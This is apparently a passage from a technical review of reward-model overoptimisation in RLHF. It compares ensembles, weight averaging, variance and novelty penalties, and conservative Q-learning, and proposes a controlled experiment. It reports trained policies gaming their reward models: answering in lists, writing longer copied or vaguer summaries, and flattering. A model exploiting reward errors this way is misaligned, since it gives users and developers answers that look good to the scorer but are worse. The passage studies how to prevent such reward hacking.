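The results for the combining rules differ from those of Coste and colleagues. At the largest size, the judge's average score was 0.59 using a single model, 0.74 using the lowest of five scores and 0.83 using their mean. If the models' errors were noise of equal size, we would expect the same order, with the lowest score achieving 65% of the mean's benefit, close to the measured 61%. At the smallest size, the lowest score did slightly better than the mean. Perhaps small reward models extrapolate more erratically, which would also fit the success of pessimism with Coste and colleagues' small proxies, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

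### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for behaviours that the ensembles had failed to prevent. A chatbot trained for helpfulness began answering with a list about half the time. Summaries of posts roughly doubled in length and copied longer passages from the originals. A model rewarded for factual consistency with a news article wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer details to get wrong. In each case, the ensemble's members had rewarded the same behaviour.

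The lists are the most informative case. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data were lists, so labellers showed no overall preference for them. Label error is therefore an unlikely explanation, although labellers may have liked lists for some prompts and disliked them for others. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data. Length is more ambiguous, since labellers did prefer slightly longer summaries.

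Reinforcement learning also showed more overoptimisation when judged by PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, than when judged by the model trained on that data. The worked example predicts this, because a judge that shares the reward models' errors measures only part of the gap.

### Averaging the parameters

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory and computation of one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single network. This works only if the models start from the same pretrained network, so that their parameters remain compatible. The models differ in learning rate, data order and, in some runs, the checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts.

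Averaging parameters does almost the same as averaging scores, but Ramé and colleagues explain a difference with a simplified two-layer model. Each training run learns to use feature $j$ of an answer with probability $p_j$. With many runs, the average score gives the feature a weight proportional to $p_j$. In the averaged network, the feature has to pass through two averaged layers, and its weight is proportional to

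$$p_j \times p_j = p_j^2$$

A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight whether the runs' scores or their parameters are averaged. A feature that only a fifth of the runs learn gets a weight of 0.2 from averaging scores and 0.04 from averaging parameters. Averaging parameters therefore more strongly suppresses what only a few runs learn, such as a wrong label that one run has memorised.

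"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" compares averaging the weights of several reward models with averaging their scores, after reversing 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and was more accurate on summaries from new models, though by two percentage points at most. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with the weight average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse in performance but didn't raise its peak.

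The judge in those comparisons was the language model that had supplied the training labels, so we can't tell from the 79.4% whether averaging helps against label error. The $p_j^2$ argument implies that it shouldn't. If the labels reward length, every run learns to reward length, and averaging the networks leaves that bias intact. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saved computation by putting three output layers on one shared network, and reached gold rewards similar to those of three separate models. The output layers can differ only in how they weigh shared features, so this result suggests that full ensembles with common pretraining may not be very diverse either. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which varying small added components throughout the network worked better than varying only the output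 layer.

### Penalties for disagreement

The variance penalty came to preference training from offline reinforcement learning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how it relates to the other two rules. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over rewards, for which an ensemble is one rough estimate. An imagined adversary may then swap this distribution for a worse one, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest expected reward the adversary can achieve, including that cost, is

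$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is large, the adversary can change very little, so the formula gives a value close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the value approaches the lowest score. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the value is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, the mean minus a variance penalty.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4. The exact formula gives 0.43 at $\beta = 1$ and −0.84 at $\beta = 0.1$. The variance penalty gives 0.68 and −5.8, and −5.8 is far below the lowest of the ten scores. The penalty also depends on the variance, which is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small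 ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores.

The adversary is an extra assumption. A developer who trusted the distribution and wanted the highest expected reward would use the mean, however uncertain the reward was. Pessimism makes sense for someone who suspects that the distribution is wrong. There is good reason to suspect this with an ensemble, because its spread doesn't include the error its models share. If all ten models overrate flattery by the same amount, the variance penalty for that error is zero.

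### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

One way around this is to measure how unusual an answer is, whether or not the reward models agree about it. The best-of-n method in *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from an answer. The training answers come from the language model and need no labels. The network's prediction error is larger on answers unlike these, so the method subtracts that error from the reward.

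The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples. The network learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult tasks outside mathematics. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
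| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model helped once the penalty removed the most unusual answers, as the coverage view predicts. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked best. The reward model made results worse there even with the penalty, so it probably scored some answers wrongly even when they weren't especially unusual.

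Some of the penalty's gain may also have a simpler explanation, which is that it favours answers that follow instructions. The prompt asks for the final answer in a particular format. On one problem, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was wrong and ignored the format, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. On another, the reward model ranked a correct answer in the right format only 976th, and adding the penalty moved it to first. A more accurate prediction network also gave slightly worse selections because it predicted the features of strange answers too well, so the penalty is evidently a rough measure of coverage.

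In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) build a similar check into their reward model, InfoRM. It compresses each answer into a short, noisy code and computes the score from the code alone. Training favours codes that predict the preference label and penalises codes that keep other information about the answer. During reinforcement learning, a second penalty applies to answers whose codes are far from those of the starting policy's answers.

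Compression barely changed a Llama 2 model's accuracy on held-out comparisons about helpfulness (73.6% to 73.7%), but raised it from 64.9% to 68.7% on the less familiar comparisons in the RewardBench benchmark. With GPT-4 as judge, policies trained with InfoRM also beat those trained with ensembles or averaged parameters in nearly every comparison. But those rivals apparently trained without a KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues had found necessary for ensembles. On harmlessness prompts with a Qwen model, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty won 37.8% of comparisons against InfoRM without one and lost 29.7%. When the penalty on distant codes was added to InfoRM, the ordinary model won 27.1% and lost 33.9%.

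GPT-4 flagged some answers as exploiting the reward model, and these clustered far from the starting policy's answers, which supports the coverage view. However, GPT-4 was checking for known faults, such as repetition and excessive caution. The method also defines irrelevant information as whatever doesn't help predict the labels, so if labellers reward flattery, it keeps information about flattery.

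### What carries over from batch learning

Double estimation, which uses separate data to choose an action and to value it, can also be used to check progress when training a language model. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a similar 2022 experiment at Anthropic that trained a chatbot with one reward model and measured its progress with another, fitted to separate preference data. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Unlike the second estimate in FQI, the second score doesn't change the policy unless the developer uses it to decide when to stop, and it can't reveal errors that both reward models share.

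Taking the lowest of several estimates carries over less well to reward models. In Maxmin FQI, the low values help because they offset the upward bias that each maximum adds to the targets. When a developer picks among answers to one prompt, lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change which answer scores highest. Taking the lowest score therefore helps only where the models' scores vary more for bad answers than for good ones.

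Taking the lowest score across reward models also requires their scores to share a zero point, which preference data don't provide. Suppose one reward model gives answers A and B scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest scores are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so B ranks higher. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the lowest scores become 1.0 and 0.5, so A ranks higher. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Averaging doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores raises every answer's average equally.

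Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a standard method for offline reinforcement learning. It adds a term to the regression that pushes down the values of actions the learned policy favours and pushes up those of actions in the log. For one state, a simple version minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{log}}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{log}}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

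where $y$ is the usual target, $\pi_{\text{log}}$ is the policy that produced the log and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. Setting the derivative with respect to each $Q(s,a)$ to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

CQL lowers the value of buying by $49\alpha$ if the policy buys in half of all crashes and the traders in the log bought in 1% of them. If both buy equally often, the value doesn't change. Averaged over the policy's actions, the reduction is $\alpha(C^\pi - 1)$, where $C^\pi$ is the coverage coefficient, so CQL penalises poor coverage in the same way as the χ² penalty.

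CQL suits preference data better than taking the lowest score does. The first bracket is a difference between two averages for the same prompt, so a constant added to every score cancels, as it does in the Bradley-Terry loss that would replace the squared error. But CQL does less in preference training than in FQI, where it also stops overrated actions from inflating the next round's targets. It may also be more cautious than preference training requires, because a developer can ask people to label unfamiliar answers, while an analyst with an old log can't test unfamiliar trades.

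CQL does very little about a fault that is already common in the reference policy's answers. If the reference policy gives an answer once in 10,000 samples, a policy that always gives it makes it 10,000 times as likely. If the reference policy flatters in 20% of its answers, a policy that always flatters, but doesn't otherwise change its answers, makes each flattering answer only 5 times as likely. With $\alpha = 0.001$, CQL would lower the rare answer's score by about 10 and the flattering answers' scores by 0.004. A penalty strong enough to remove a 0.5 bonus for flattery would prevent almost any change to the policy.

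### An experiment that would separate the views

Existing studies either change several things at once or change only one suspected cause. A cleaner test would define a gold reward model as the truth, as Coste and colleagues did, and vary noise, coverage and label error separately.

| Cause | What the researcher changes | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | one label per pair, or sixteen independent labels | the prompts and answers |
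| Coverage | all answers from the reference policy, or half from a partly optimised one | the prompts and the number of labels |
| Label error | a bonus of 0, 0.25 or 0.5 for flattery when generating labels | the answers, the number of labels and the gold reward |

The labels should come from the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the gold reward plus any bonus for flattery. Pairs with similar scores then get more mistaken labels than pairs with a clear difference, which is more realistic than reversing a fixed share of labels. The gold reward should not depend on flattery, so that the bonus is entirely an error. At least one set of proxies should be as large as the gold model, since a small proxy may fail because it can't represent the gold reward.

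For each combination, the researcher would train several reward models on one set of labels and several more on independently drawn labels, varying the pretraining within both groups. Four models would then score each policy at a given KL divergence: the reward model used to train it, another trained on the same labels, one trained on fresh labels, and the gold model. The difference between the same-label and fresh-label scores would show how much of the error comes from chance in the labels, which an ordinary ensemble can't reveal.

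If noise is the main cause, sixteen labels per pair should close most of the gap between the first score and the gold reward, and averaging models trained on separate labels should work nearly as well. If coverage is the main cause, a given number of extra labels should help a lot on the policy's new answers but little on the old ones, and penalties for disagreement or novelty should work better than the plain average. If label error is the main cause, the gap should grow with the bonus while the first three scores stay close. Running all the combinations would also show whether the causes interact, such as whether labels on the policy's own answers make flattery worse by adding more examples of it.

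The same design would work for FQI in a simulated currency market where the true action values are known. The researcher would vary the number of trading days, delete purchases made during sharp falls, and set the fee too low when computing rewards. With $\gamma = 0$, later rounds cannot inflate the values, so the results should resemble those for language models if the comparison is sound. Repeating the test at $\gamma = 0.99$ would show which remedies work in batch learning because they stop errors from building up over rounds.
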